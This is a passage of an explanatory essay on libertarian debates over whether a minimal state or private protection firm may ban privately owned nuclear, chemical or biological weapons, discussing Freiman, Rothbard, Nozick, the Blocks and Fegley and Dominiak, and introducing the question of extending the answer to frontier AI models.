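# May a minimal state ban private weapons of mass destruction, and does the answer extend to frontier AI?

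## What is a night-watchman state, and why is a private atomic bomb a problem for it?

Libertarianism is a family of political views on which each person has strong rights over their body, labour and property, and very little force is permissible against anyone who respects the same rights in others. Some libertarians accept a minimal state, or night-watchman state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does nothing else. Anarcho-capitalists reject the state and would leave protection and law to private firms and courts. Both groups have trouble with weapons of mass destruction, which are nuclear, biological or chemical weapons that can kill large numbers of people indiscriminately. Someone who owns such a weapon but never uses it seems to have taken nothing and hurt nobody. A government or firm that may act only against wrongdoers therefore seems to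 have no ground for taking the weapon away, even though hardly anyone would agree to live near it.

### Bobby's bomb

The philosopher Christopher Freiman illustrates the problem with an imaginary case in *A Dissenting View on Guns*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians. Bobby, a brilliant scientist, builds a working atomic bomb in his garage and puts it on his mantelpiece as a trophy. He has no plans to attack anyone, because he strictly follows the non-aggression principle, which allows a person to use or threaten force only against someone who has used or threatened it first. Freiman thinks Bobby obviously should not have the bomb, because the risk to other people is too great.

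Freiman's real target is the debate about guns. He applies three common libertarian arguments against gun control to the bomb. The first is that guns are a means of self-defence, but so is the bomb if Bobby puts a sign on his lawn warning intruders that he will set it off. (To meet the objection that Bobby would die too, Freiman gives him a bomb shelter, or replaces the bomb with a lethal synthetic airborne disease to which Bobby is immune.) The second is that guns are private property, but Bobby also acquired his materials justly and mixed his labour with them, which on John Locke's account makes the bomb his. The third is that guns help citizens resist a tyrannical government, but an atomic bomb should deter one at least as well as a handgun. Freiman concludes that since none of these arguments entitles Bobby to his bomb, they cannot settle the matter for guns either.

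He takes no side on gun control, but concludes that weapons policy should rest on costs and benefits. Whether wide access to guns raises or lowers the general risk of violent death, for example, is a question for social scientists.

The parable seriously weakens the three arguments in the unqualified form Freiman gives them, but defenders of gun rights sometimes qualify them. An essay in Public Discourse (2018) limits the right of self-defence to means in proportion to the threats a person can reasonably expect. On this view, ordinary Americans do not need Patriot missiles against one another, while Christians in the Middle East under constant threat from ISIS fighters may be entitled to machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades. Bobby's bomb fails this test as a defence against burglars, because a nuclear explosion is out of proportion to the threat they pose. The property argument is harder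 to limit in this way, because people may normally own things they do not need, such as forty chainsaws. A proportionality test might even help Bobby's argument about tyranny, if the government he fears has nuclear weapons.

Freiman's step to costs and benefits is less secure. He shows that three arguments from rights prove too much, but another argument from rights might do better. His own reason for disarming Bobby is the intolerable risk to the neighbours, and the neighbours might have a right to be free of that risk. Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* is a reply along these lines, based on the neighbours' property rights, and the philosopher Robert Nozick had his own theory about when people may forbid a risky act. The choice between rights and cost-benefit analysis matters because libertarians of Nozick's kind deny that the state may trade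 one person's rights against other people's gains.

### The minimal state and its anarchist rivals

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of the minimal state. His state may protect people and enforce their agreements, which in practice means police, courts and an army. It may not force some citizens to aid others or restrict people for their own good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* gives the example of a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, which this state could not pass. Likewise, only the danger to others could justify taking away Bobby's bomb, not the risk that he might blow himself up.

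Commentators disagree about how a minimal state would fund itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may tax citizens for police, courts and defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, it does not tax at all, and the philosopher Eric Mack, in an essay for the fiftieth anniversary of Nozick's book, describes it as a business that sells protection to customers. Nozick himself described the minimal state as a protection monopoly plus vouchers "financed from tax revenues", but elsewhere he put taxes on earnings on a par with forced labour. The dispute has some bearing on weapons because inspectors have to be paid.

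The economist Murray Rothbard, whose long conversation with Nozick sparked Nozick's interest in the subject, thought even a night-watchman state was too much. Under anarcho-capitalism, as Mack describes it, people would buy protection from competing firms. A woman whose house was burgled would call her firm. If the suspect were a client of another firm, the two firms would go to an arbitrator under rules they had agreed on beforehand. Dissatisfied clients could switch firms, much as people switch insurers (Essential Scholars, 2023). Honest firms could suppress an outlaw firm that sold its services to criminals. But a firm that shut down its honest competitors would violate their rights, and Rothbard objects that a state must do this to be a state.

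The two camps' differences matter less for the case of the bomb than their agreement that individuals have the right to defend themselves and may authorise someone else to do it for them. Nozick's state has no special moral standing beyond that. It is the most powerful protector, and it enforces principles that anyone may enforce. So whether the night watchman may confiscate Bobby's bomb depends on whether the woman next door may walk into his house and take it. If Bobby has threatened her, she may use force against him. Otherwise, the answer depends on what else counts as wronging her.

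### Aggression, constraints and boundaries

Rothbard writes in a Mises Daily essay that "no one may threaten or commit violence" against another's person or property. Econlib compares this non-aggression principle to the playground rule that the child who punches first is in the wrong. Libertarians are distinctive in holding governments to the same rule. Long explains in *Nonaggression Axiom* that officials who force people to do anything more than refrain from aggression therefore become aggressors themselves. By this reasoning, if Bobby has not aggressed against anyone, an officer who confiscates his bomb is committing aggression.

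On this view, harm differs from aggression. A baker who draws away a rival's customers harms the rival, perhaps badly, without using force on anyone. To establish that Bobby is an aggressor, someone therefore has to show that he interferes with his neighbours' persons or property by force, or threatens to. It isn't enough that they sleep poorly or that their houses have lost value.

The principle also does not tell anyone to minimize the total amount of aggression in the world. Long gives the example that a government may not conscript citizens even to deter an invasion that would do them greater violence. Nozick likewise describes rights in general as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. His example is a mob enraged by a crime and rampaging through a town. Punishing a man known to be innocent might calm the mob and spare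 many victims, but nobody may punish him. Nozick argues that each person has only one life and that no larger social being exists that could gain from the sacrifice.

Freiman's proposal conflicts with Nozick's theory because a cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across different people, and Nozick denies that such a sum can justify sacrificing anyone's rights. If Bobby has a right to keep the bomb, then for Nozick the state cannot justify confiscating it by showing that this would save many lives on average. A defender of side constraints who wants the bomb gone has to show either that Bobby never had that right or that taking the bomb is a legitimate act of defence.

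Nozick left two possible exceptions to his side constraints. In a footnote he raised the question of whether the constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid it. A nuclear explosion in a city is a clear case of such horror, so he left open whether rights may be violated to prevent one. He also allowed force against what he called an innocent threat. If someone throws a man down a well, the falling man has done nothing wrong, but on Nozick's reading the ban on aggression does not stop a person at the bottom from using force to save herself. Nozick gives her a ray gun and asks whether she may fire it, not whether she may own one. By extension, Bobby's peaceful character would not protect a bomb that was about to go off, but a bomb sitting on a mantelpiece does not yet threaten anyone in the way the falling man does.

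Nozick imagined a line around each person, enclosing the area that the person's rights protect, and called entering this area without permission a boundary crossing. A punch in the street violates the victim's rights, but boxers consent to being punched. Nozick asked whether crossings without consent should be forbidden altogether or allowed if the person who crosses pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than before. A person who takes a neighbour's car can perhaps compensate the neighbour for the loss, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a killer cannot compensate the victim afterwards.

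Detonating the bomb is therefore an easy case, because it would cross the boundaries of everyone in range and make it impossible to compensate most of them. Libertarians disagree about whether Bobby crosses anyone's boundary earlier, by building and keeping the bomb, and whether the mere chance of a later crossing justifies stopping him.

### Three kinds of weapon

Freiman moves from an atomic bomb to an airborne disease in a single parenthesis. The switch doesn't matter for his purpose, but the arguments about banning weapons depend on features that the two don't share.

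Nobody can use a nuclear weapon in a populated place and harm only an attacker. The Hiroshima bomb destroyed nearly everything within about a mile, and fallout drifts with the wind. The explosion does not reproduce itself, however, and the bomb requires unusual ingredients. The fuel is a greater obstacle than the design. Michigan Public's *North Korea Designed A Nuke. So Did This Truck Driver* (2017) profiles John Coster-Mullen, a private individual who reverse-engineered America's first nuclear weapons and published a book on his findings. But natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Raising that share to bomb grade takes industrial plant that few states run, which makes the garage the least realistic part of Bobby's story.

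Chemical weapons poison people directly and do not multiply. The harm may stay inside a closed room, but in the open a cloud of gas drifts before it thins out. Many of the ingredients are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, the gas that the German army released at Ypres in 1915.

Biological weapons use living organisms or their toxins, and they differ from one another as much as they differ from other weapons of mass destruction. Anthrax sickens people who breathe in its spores but rarely passes between people. Smallpox does pass between people, so an attacker who released it in one city could kill people on another continent. Unlike a bomb or a gas, a contagious weapon spreads by itself. Much of the equipment for growing microbes is also common, since vaccine makers and hospital laboratories use it every day. A state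 could stop nearly every would-be Bobby by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, but it has no similar single point of control over disease.

### The terms for AI, and the two questions

Artificial intelligence shares some of these features. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A model has open weights when its developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Rothbard died in 1995 and Nozick in 2002, before today's models existed, so any application of their principles to AI is an inference.

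May a minimal state, or a private firm in its place, forbid Bobby to own his bomb before he has harmed or threatened anyone, and if so, on what ground? Does that ground also cover a highly capable AI model on a private computer? The second answer depends heavily on the first. If Bobby must give up his bomb because any use of it would harm innocent people, the same reason doesn't apply to a model that mostly translates letters and writes software. But if the reason is the size of the risk, a ban may also cover the model, despite its everyday usefulness.

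## Is a weapon unlawful if it cannot be aimed only at aggressors?

In *War, Peace, and the State* (1963), Rothbard argued that nobody may use a nuclear weapon, even in self-defence, because nobody can aim one only at wrongdoers. The essay is about wars between governments, but the argument starts with two private individuals, so it also applies to Bobby.

### Jones, Smith and the bystanders

In Rothbard's example, Smith is stealing from Jones. Jones may use force to stop him, but he may not bomb a building with other people in it or fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. If he does, he becomes a worse criminal than Smith, who only stole. Rothbard makes no exception for good motives, so even someone who is starving or rescuing relatives may not attack an innocent person. A court might later be lenient with Jones, but in the meantime the bystanders may use force to stop him. Jones cannot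 justify the attack by saying he would rather die than lose his freedom, because he is risking other people's lives.

Rothbard argued that nuclear weapons differ from older arms in kind, and not only in degree, as conservatives of the time often said. He replied that even a difference in degree is very big when the degree is a number of human lives, but his main argument was about the difference in kind. An archer or rifleman can choose to hit only his attacker, while someone with a nuclear bomb cannot, however good his intentions. People can also murder with bows, but what mattered to Rothbard was that they can use them without hurting anyone innocent. A weapon passes this pinpointing test if its user can confine its harm to aggressors. By this standard Rothbard condemned even conventional aerial bombs, with one "extremely rare" exception for a vast area whose inhabitants are all criminals.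 He repeated the argument almost unchanged in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982).

The same reasoning answers Freiman's point that an atomic bomb should deter a tyrant at least as well as a handgun. Rothbard observed that rebels and the government they fight live in the same territory, so neither can use nuclear weapons without blowing itself up. A rebel can aim a handgun at the tyrant's soldiers, but Bobby's bomb would also kill the people he hopes to free.

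Libertarians disagree about whether the rule protecting bystanders is absolute. Walter Block (2011), a follower of Rothbard, discusses an attacker who hides behind a hostage and shoots at a third person, who can survive only by shooting the hostage. Under Rothbard's rule, the third person may not shoot. Block argues that he may, based on a theory he calls negative homesteading. Ordinary homesteading gives the first person to use something unowned a right to it. Block extends this idea to misfortune, arguing that the hostage suffered it first and may not pass it on to someone else. A reply on Mises Wire objects that homesteading means acquiring unowned property by mixing one's labour with it, so the term does not apply here.

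If Block is right, defenders may sometimes kill innocent people, so a weapon cannot be condemned just because it will do so. But his exception would not easily cover a nuclear bomb, because the hostage's body is between the gunman and his target, while most people within range of a bomb are not shielding anyone.

### Weapon power and population density

Walter Block and Matthew Block (2000), in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control*, turned Rothbard's contrast into a general rule. They begin with a slippery slope argument. If owning a pistol violates nobody's rights, then neither does owning a rifle, a machine gun, a bazooka, a tank, a battleship, a jet fighter or a nuclear bomb. They respond by asking whether anyone could use the weapon purely defensively. If so, there can be no objection to the weapon as such. They think every weapon on the list passes this test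 except the nuclear bomb.

The test does not require perfect accuracy, since people miss with pistols, baseball bats and even fingernails. A weapon passes if its user can aim it and so, at least in principle, confine the damage to wrongdoers. A missile that landed at random would fail. The standard is lenient enough that a machine gun passes, because a careful owner could hit only attackers, even if careless owners often kill passers-by.

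The Blocks then raise a difficulty for their own rule. If a meteor were heading for Earth, as in the film *Armageddon*, someone could blow it up with a hydrogen bomb and harm nobody. The bomb would then have a purely defensive use, and anyone could own one. They take this science-fiction case seriously because they think libertarian principles should hold in all possible universes. They answer that the owner must also have the means to launch the bomb at the meteor. Such rockets cost billions of dollars, so this requirement should keep most people from owning hydrogen bombs.

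This answer depends on the price of rockets, and a rich enough person could meet the condition. The Blocks concede in a note that the problem may return if interplanetary rockets become cheap. SpaceX, a private company, launched a probe towards Jupiter in 2024.

The meteor leads them to argue more broadly that the more densely people live, the less powerful the weapons they may own. They draw this as a downward-sloping curve. The vertical axis shows weapon power, from fingernails through knives, guns, tanks and TNT to the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb. The horizontal axis shows population density, from nearly empty outer space to a world as full as a crowded phone booth.

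In space, people may own about as many hydrogen bombs as they like. If 1,000 people were spread evenly over Jupiter, each would have about 60 million square kilometres, an area larger than Asia, and could keep an atomic bomb in the basement. In the Sahara or Antarctica, fallout from a bomb would still affect at least a few innocent people, but someone could conceivably own a "clean" atomic bomb or a large amount of TNT. In the phone-booth world, nobody could fire a pistol without hitting a bystander, so the law could ban pistols and perhaps knives.

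Some arithmetic shows why density matters. Suppose a weapon kills everyone within an area of A square kilometres, where D people live on each square kilometre. If it goes off at a random spot, it kills A × D people on average. For a weapon that is lethal over 10 square kilometres:

- in a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, it endangers 10 × 10,000 = 100,000 people;
- in a wilderness with 0.0001 people per square kilometre, it endangers 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 people, or one person for every thousand explosions.

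A law could set a maximum, k, for this product. The largest permitted lethal area would then be k/D, which is a rectangular hyperbola. If k were one person, the limit would be 100 square metres in the city and 10,000 square kilometres in the wilderness. Block and Block mention the hyperbola but say they are not claiming that power and density can be meaningfully combined this way.

They had good reason to be cautious. Weapons differ in more than the area they cover, and it is hard to see how a libertarian could choose k. Any value above zero would mean accepting some innocent deaths, which Rothbard's rule forbids, but setting k to zero would mean banning every weapon that might hit a bystander, including the rifle.

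Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that density is the wrong test. A busy nightclub is as crowded as a phone booth, but no libertarian principle bans pistols there. The owner decides which weapons to allow, and customers who dislike the rules can go elsewhere. Fegley and Dominiak ask instead whether a weapon's owner violates the rights of neighbouring property owners.

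This correction matters because the Blocks start from property rights and then hardly mention them again. But it helps the owner of a pistol much more than it helps Bobby. The club's customers have agreed to its rules, but the people in the next street have not, and an atomic bomb would kill them too. Bobby would need the consent of everyone within range, including anyone downwind. So density is best understood as a rough guide to how many people would have to consent.

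### Germs, gas and a bomb at sea

Rothbard mentioned germ warfare only in passing, and Block and Block wrote mainly about guns and bombs, so applying their test to other weapons is an inference.

A contagious pathogen is the hardest weapon to confine. The arithmetic above assumes a fixed lethal area, but infected people carry a disease with them, so the number at risk depends on whom they meet. Someone who released smallpox in an attacker's desert camp would fail the test if one infected soldier then flew home. A sparse population slows an outbreak but may not stop it. The only use that would clearly pass resembles Rothbard's region of criminals, with the aggressors in a place that nobody enters or leaves until the disease has died out. Anthrax is barely contagious, so for this test it is more like a gas.

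A defender who released a nerve agent in a sealed bunker occupied only by attackers would hurt nobody else, provided that none of it leaked out and no rescuer came in too soon. Since the Blocks ask only whether such a use is possible, they would apparently have to let people own nerve agents. But walls don't protect innocent people who are inside with the attackers. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a knockout gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died.

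A low-yield nuclear weapon might also pass if someone fired it at a pirate ship in mid-ocean, with no captives aboard and no other vessel nearby. Fallout can reach more distant vessels, though. In 1954 fallout from Castle Bravo, a much larger American test, sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. Still, Rothbard exaggerated when he wrote that modern weapons cannot be pinpointed at all. Block and Block themselves accept that someone could keep an extremely small nuclear weapon in the Sahara or the Nevada desert, or underground, if it could go off there without violating anyone's rights.

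A bomb small enough to fit on a boat will also fit in a van. Bobby could keep one in his garage and say that he intends to use it only against pirates. If one possible harmless use is enough, his bomb passes the pinpointing test, and so would almost any weapon. The Blocks could reply, as they did about the meteor, that he must have the means to use it in the right place, but he could meet that requirement by buying a boat, which is much cheaper than a rocket. They could also insist that he keep the bomb somewhere remote, but that would help only if it stayed there. Judging whether it would stay requires estimating risk, which the pinpointing test was supposed to make unnecessary.

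### Could deterrence be the defensive use?

A bomb can deter attackers without exploding. The sign on Bobby's lawn is meant to keep burglars away, and if it works, nobody gets hurt. If deterrence counts as a purely defensive use, even a large nuclear weapon in a city passes the test.

*Minimum Deterrence as a Vulnerability in the Market Provision of National Defense* (Newhard 2017) argues for private nuclear weapons on a larger scale. Newhard, an economist, considers how private protection firms could defend a stateless society against invasion by its neighbours. He thinks they would need nuclear weapons, because with them a firm that cannot win a war could still punish the invader.

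Tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells and short-range missiles, have the best claim to pass the pinpointing test, because they are meant for the battlefield and an invading army is an aggressor. But Newhard points out that they would explode on the clients' own land, so an invader might doubt that the firm would fire them. He therefore thinks an arsenal may be most useful if it can strike deep inside enemy territory, and he wants the enemy to fear for its cities as well as its army. He acknowledges that attacks on civilians break the non-aggression principle, and recommends that anarchists stop applying the principle to outsiders where their defence requires it.

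Newhard may be right about what would deter an invader, but he proposes suspending libertarian principles and does not show that nuclear deterrence is compatible with them. Murphy, in *Libertarian Law and Military Defense*, replies that a free society would draw its strength from a total commitment to property rights and the protection of innocent life. Whether nuclear deterrence has kept the peace between states is a separate, disputed question.

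Mises Wire's *Nuclear Weapons* responds to a similar argument by the economist Bertrand Lemennicier, who holds that the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely. According to the article, the owner of a nuclear weapon is already using it whenever the threat works, just as a robber can use a gun without firing it. This alone does not show that the threat is wrong, because a woman who points a rifle at an intruder also uses her gun without firing and does nothing wrong. She threatens only the intruder, whereas Bobby cannot carry out his threat without killing his neighbours, even if he addresses his sign only to burglars. The neighbours have no control over whether a burglar ignores the sign. *Murray Rothbard on War and Foreign Policy* (Coyne and Yatsyshina 2024) similarly describes nuclear "defence" by states as a threat to annihilate innocent people.

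The non-aggression principle also covers threats, so Bobby cannot excuse himself by saying that he is only bluffing, since a bluff protects him only if people believe it. Deterrence therefore counts as a defensive use only when the owner could carry out the threat against aggressors alone. A large bomb in a city fails this test because it would also kill bystanders.

### From wrongful use to a ban

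Even if Bobby could never rightly set off his bomb or threaten to, it doesn't follow that anyone may take it from him. A museum may own a medieval rack, although nobody could rightly use it on a prisoner.

Rothbard's writings support both answers. In the 1963 essay, he rejects the old saying that what matters is the will to use arms, not the arms themselves. Because nobody can use nuclear weapons selectively, he says, "their very existence must be condemned". But in Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an excerpt from *The Ethics of Liberty*, he says that everyone has an absolute right to bear arms for self-defence "or any other licit purpose", and that the crime lies in using them to attack or threaten people. A threat must also be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may respond with force. Otherwise, he argues, people could justify almost any restriction as a defence against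 some future crime, as supporters of Prohibition did when they said that drinking leads to crime. This second position seems to protect Bobby, who wants the bomb for a peaceful purpose, as a trophy, and has not begun to attack anyone.

The two passages conflict less if the first is mainly about governments. In the essay Rothbard moves from condemning the weapons to calling on states to disarm, and he does not discuss seizing a bomb from a peaceful private owner. He also regards every state as a criminal organisation because it lives on taxes. So in his view disarming a state does not wrong an innocent owner, though disarming Bobby might.

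Block and Block do apply the ban to private owners. They imagine a collector who wants a hydrogen bomb in his city basement only to contemplate it. They would let him have the empty casing but not a working device, because nobody could confine the harm it would do. But the collector isn't proposing to set it off, so the Blocks also have to show that he wrongs his neighbours merely by keeping it. Block (2023) argues in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control* that possessing a nuclear weapon is in itself a violation of rights. Fegley and Dominiak deny that possession alone can violate anyone's rights.

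The pinpointing test does weaken Bobby's position in one respect. A pistol owner can object that disarming her would make it harder to defend herself, but Bobby cannot say this about a bomb he could never rightly use for defence. He can still object that the bomb is his property, as the museum can about its rack, and his neighbours need a different argument to answer that objection.

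## Does owning such a weapon violate anyone's rights before it is used?

In *From Slingshot to Nukes*, Watner says he thinks the objection from property is decisive, and he would not draw a line between a sporting gun and a suitcase-size nuclear weapon. He is an anarchist who advocates nonviolent resistance, and he wrote the article after watching a gun control debate in which the two speakers had to say where they would draw that line.

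Watner argues that people own their bodies and therefore their labour, so they own what they homestead with it and may sell it or give it away. A nuclear weapon consists of natural resources that people have worked on, so if everyone involved acquired the materials honestly, the last buyer owns the weapon as fully as he owns a chair. Watner admits that this is a big assumption, because governments developed nuclear weapons for their wars. He considers it irrelevant whether anyone could use the weapon defensively, since a person may own something without ever using it. The owner remains liable for using it responsibly, as the owner of a car or a knife does. Watner adds that people can also make threats with a tree branch, yet nobody concludes that owning trees should be a crime.

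The argument is strong because it does not depend on the bomb being useful, so the pinpointing test, which concerns use, cannot refute it. But it proves only that Bobby owns the bomb. A man who owns a car may still not park it on someone else's lawn. Bobby's neighbors object to having an armed bomb in the next garage without claiming that it belongs to them, and he would still own it if they made him move it to a desert. Watner's comparison with cars has a further weakness, since a driver can usually compensate the people he injures and Bobby could not.

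Watner also cites the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a student of Rothbard's, who wrote that a stateless society would put no restrictions on owning "firearms or other weapons". Hoppe seems to have had guns in mind, though the phrase literally covers a nuclear bomb. In a 2012 talk on the same theme, *Hoppe Lecture at Modelhof Academy*, Hoppe (2026) called weapon ownership "sacrosanct", and all his examples were small arms or household tools. He mentioned armed bank clerks and stagecoach passengers in the Wild West, Swiss citizens with assault rifles, and an insurer that would look suspicious if it told its clients to hand over their hammers, knives and firearms.

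Kinsella (2025) names Hoppe as the adviser and "Godfather" of *The Universal Principles of Liberty*, a statement of anarcho-capitalist law that Kinsella wrote with several other lawyers. The document condemns general bans on defensive weapons but makes an exception for devices of mass destruction. Hoppe may not agree with every clause, but one phrase is not enough to show that he agrees with Watner on nuclear weapons.

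### Is possession an act?

Walter Block holds that Bobby violates his neighbours' rights just by having the bomb in a city. Fegley and Dominiak reply that this is impossible. Libertarian rights are negative: they require others only to refrain from certain acts, so only an act can violate them. Possession, however, is a status, a relation between a person, a thing and everyone the person can keep away from it. Fegley and Dominiak add that even American possession offences do not really punish possession. The legal philosopher Michael Moore observes that these offences generally require either acquiring the thing or failing to get rid of it.

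In his 2023 rejoinder, quoted at length in Fegley and Dominiak's *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (2025), Block answers that the law may punish a thief for possessing stolen goods. Likewise, he says, a kidnapper who has finished capturing his victim and now merely possesses her in his basement is still committing a crime. Even keeping an apple is an act in the economic sense, Block says, because the owner could have sold it and chose not to. He agrees that nobody should go to prison for possessing drugs or pornography, since those offences have no victim.

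The apple is Block's weakest example. Economists of his Austrian school count refraining as a kind of action. But Fegley and Dominiak reply that if the law did the same, a bystander who let a stranger drown would be an aggressor, and libertarians would have to accept a duty to rescue. Block himself has often said that omissions are not actions for legal purposes.

They argue that the kidnapper acted when he locked the door, and that everything since has been an effect of that act. If the kidnapping were a continuing act, he would be carrying it out in his sleep, and if he died just after turning the key, he would still be kidnapping his victim two years later.

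This is a fair point about the word "act", but it doesn't settle what other people may do. The captive has a right to leave on every day of those two years, and a rescuer may break down the door even if the kidnapper is asleep or dead. So force can be legitimate when nobody is acting. But it is legitimate here because the captive belongs to herself, just as stolen goods belong to the person they were taken from, whereas the bomb belongs to Bobby. For the comparison to work, Block has to show that the neighbours have a right that the bomb's mere presence infringes, which is the point in dispute.

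The argument about possession also matters less than its prominence in the exchange suggests, because Bobby built his bomb, and building is an act. Fegley and Dominiak accept that acquiring something can violate rights, and deny only that acquiring a bomb does. Their objection about possession would therefore not apply to a law against making, buying or importing nuclear weapons. It would still protect someone who did nothing to acquire a bomb, such as a woman who inherits a house and finds one in the cellar.

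Even if owning a bomb violates no one's rights, the owner's neighbours might still be entitled to disarm it. Nozick thought that a woman at the bottom of a well might use force against an innocent man who was falling on her. Fegley and Dominiak seem to rule this out, because they say that a person must commit a forbidden act before anyone else can claim self-defence against him. If they are right, the woman may not use force against the falling man. Many people will find that harder to believe than the claim that a neighbour may disarm a bomb.

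### Is a bomb in a basement an imminent attack?

Fegley and Dominiak next object that self-defence requires an attack that is under way or about to begin. They compare acquiring a nuclear weapon to a well-known problem in criminal law, in which a woman kills her sleeping husband, who has often beaten her and will very likely do so again. In their view this is not self-defence, because the man is not attacking anyone while he sleeps, and neither is someone who has acquired a nuclear weapon but not yet begun to use it.

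Block disagrees about the wife. He thinks she may kill her husband if that is her only way to avoid future beatings, and he asks whether Fegley and Dominiak are pacifists. He also argues that any reasonable person would see a clear and present danger of the bomb going off in the middle of a large city, and he considers that danger imminent. Fegley and Dominiak object that he attributes views to them that they have never expressed, and that he assumes what he is supposed to prove, that the bomb is a threat.

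They are right that Block stretches the word. "Imminent" means about to happen, and a bomb that has sat on a mantelpiece for ten years is not about to explode in any ordinary sense. But his answer about the wife contains a better argument than his answer about the bomb. The usual reason for making people wait until an attack is imminent is that they may still be able to run away or call for help, or the attacker may change his mind. That reason doesn't apply when waiting would remove their last chance to defend themselves. A man who sees his neighbour reach for a pistol may have a second or two to react, but Bobby's neighbours would have no time between his pressing the button and their deaths. A rule that made them wait for an imminent attack would in practice forbid them to defend themselves.

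This argument weakens the imminence requirement, but the neighbours must still show that an attack is likely. The wife knows what her husband will do because he has done it before. Bobby has never attacked anyone and sincerely believes in the non-aggression principle. If the neighbours may disarm him without evidence about his intentions, they need a justification other than self-defence against an attack.

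An accident might supply such a reason, and Block's phrase about the bomb "going off" suggests that he partly has one in mind. The likelihood of an accident depends on the bomb's design. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over Palomares in Spain, and its four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them blew up when they hit the ground and scattered plutonium over the countryside, but there was no nuclear explosion. Nobody knows whether a homemade bomb would also avoid one. But an accident is not an attack, so an argument from accidents is about risk rather than aggression in the usual sense.

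### The rubber knife, the empty shell and Karen

Suppose Bobby says that his bomb is a trophy, not a weapon. Block and Block consider a similar claim from an art collector who wants to keep a live hydrogen bomb in his basement to contemplate. The Austrian school of economics, to which Walter Block belongs, puts great weight on how each person sees a thing, and the collector sees the bomb as a work of art. The Blocks reply that if anyone's perception matters, it is that of the person under threat, not the person making the threat. They also accept Rothbard's rule that the neighbours, as the accusers, must prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt, but they argue that the neighbours can do so.

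In the Blocks' example, a man rushes at a stranger with a raised knife, yelling "Kill!", and the stranger shoots him dead. The dead man was an actor practising for a part, and the knife was rubber. The Blocks think the stranger only exercised his right of self-defence, because of how the situation looked to him. The collector's neighbours may likewise judge his bomb by how it looks to them.

Fegley and Dominiak object that the actor had done nothing forbidden, so he still had his right to life and the shooter violated it. Most legal systems would call the killing wrong but excuse the shooter because his mistake was reasonable. The Blocks cannot say this, because they believe in strict liability, which holds people responsible for violating someone's rights even if they were careful and meant well. In a note to their article, they use the judgement of a reasonable person to decide whether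 there is enough proof, but strict liability to decide guilt. By their own standard, the shooter is guilty of killing an innocent man.

Block objects that Fegley and Dominiak changed his example by describing the actor as performing "in a play", where anyone would know that the knife was a prop. They call this irrelevant, but Block could have used the difference to answer them, though he does not. Someone who charges at a stranger with what looks like a knife threatens him even if the knife is fake, just as a robber with an unloaded gun does. The non-aggression principle forbids threats as well as violence, so the shooter was reacting to a forbidden act. But this explanation does not apply to Bobby, because he has not charged at anyone.

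The Blocks' own verdicts show that perception cannot be the test. They would let the collector keep an empty bomb casing but not a live bomb. If the neighbours' perception decided the matter, he would have to give up an empty casing that they believed was live, but he could keep a live bomb that they believed was only a casing. The Blocks clearly want the opposite result in both cases, so their concern is whether the object can explode.

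Fegley and Dominiak reach a similar conclusion with an imaginary neighbour, Karen, who thinks that anyone with a semi-automatic rifle is a potential mass murderer. If frightened neighbours may decide what counts as a threat, Karen may disarm her whole street. She has to trust the rifle owner to hit only aggressors, while a bomb owner's neighbours only have to trust him not to set off the bomb, which takes much less skill. Block replies that the difference between the weapons is gigantic, because a revolver can be aimed at criminals alone, while a nuclear bomb kills everyone for miles around. Fegley and Dominiak still ask why Block's feelings about the bomb should count when Karen's feelings about the rifle do not.

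Block's reply is a good one, but it compares the harm the two weapons would do if their owners turned out to be untrustworthy, not how threatened people feel. A mass shooter may kill dozens of people, and a nuclear bomb may kill a hundred thousand. Karen's case therefore refutes the claim that perceived threats decide the matter, but not the claim that the bomb is too dangerous to keep.

### Can a secret bomb be a threat?

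A bomb that nobody knows about is the clearest test of these arguments. Fegley and Dominiak point out that people can acquire weapons in secret, and they deny that a secret acquisition can be a threat. They argue that if one of them said at home that he was going to beat up the Blocks, and no one heard him, he would not have threatened anybody.

A secret bomb cannot intimidate anyone, because intimidation needs an audience, but it can still be a threat in the sense of a danger. A man who secretly digs a deep pit under a public footpath and covers it with leaves endangers everyone who walks there, and anyone who finds the pit may fill it in. Secrecy makes the danger worse, because the neighbours cannot move away, demand safeguards or bargain with the owner. The owner also cannot defend the bomb as a deterrent, because it cannot deter people who do not know about it.

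The comparison shows that Fegley and Dominiak's point about secrecy deals with only one meaning of "threat". For the other, they have to show that merely endangering people violates no right. The comparison does not prove that Bobby violates anyone's rights, because walkers will fall into the pit unless someone intervenes, while the bomb may never harm anyone.

### Who was there first?

The Mises Wire reply to Freiman takes the opposite view of danger. It begins with Rothbard's claim that all rights are property rights. On this view, there is no separate right to shout in a theatre, because the owner sets the rules and the audience accepts them. Nor is there a separate right to bear arms on someone else's land, so a landlord may forbid tenants to store nuclear weapons. Bobby's case is harder if he owns his house outright, but he still may not impose burdens on his neighbours unless he acquired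 the right to do so before they came.

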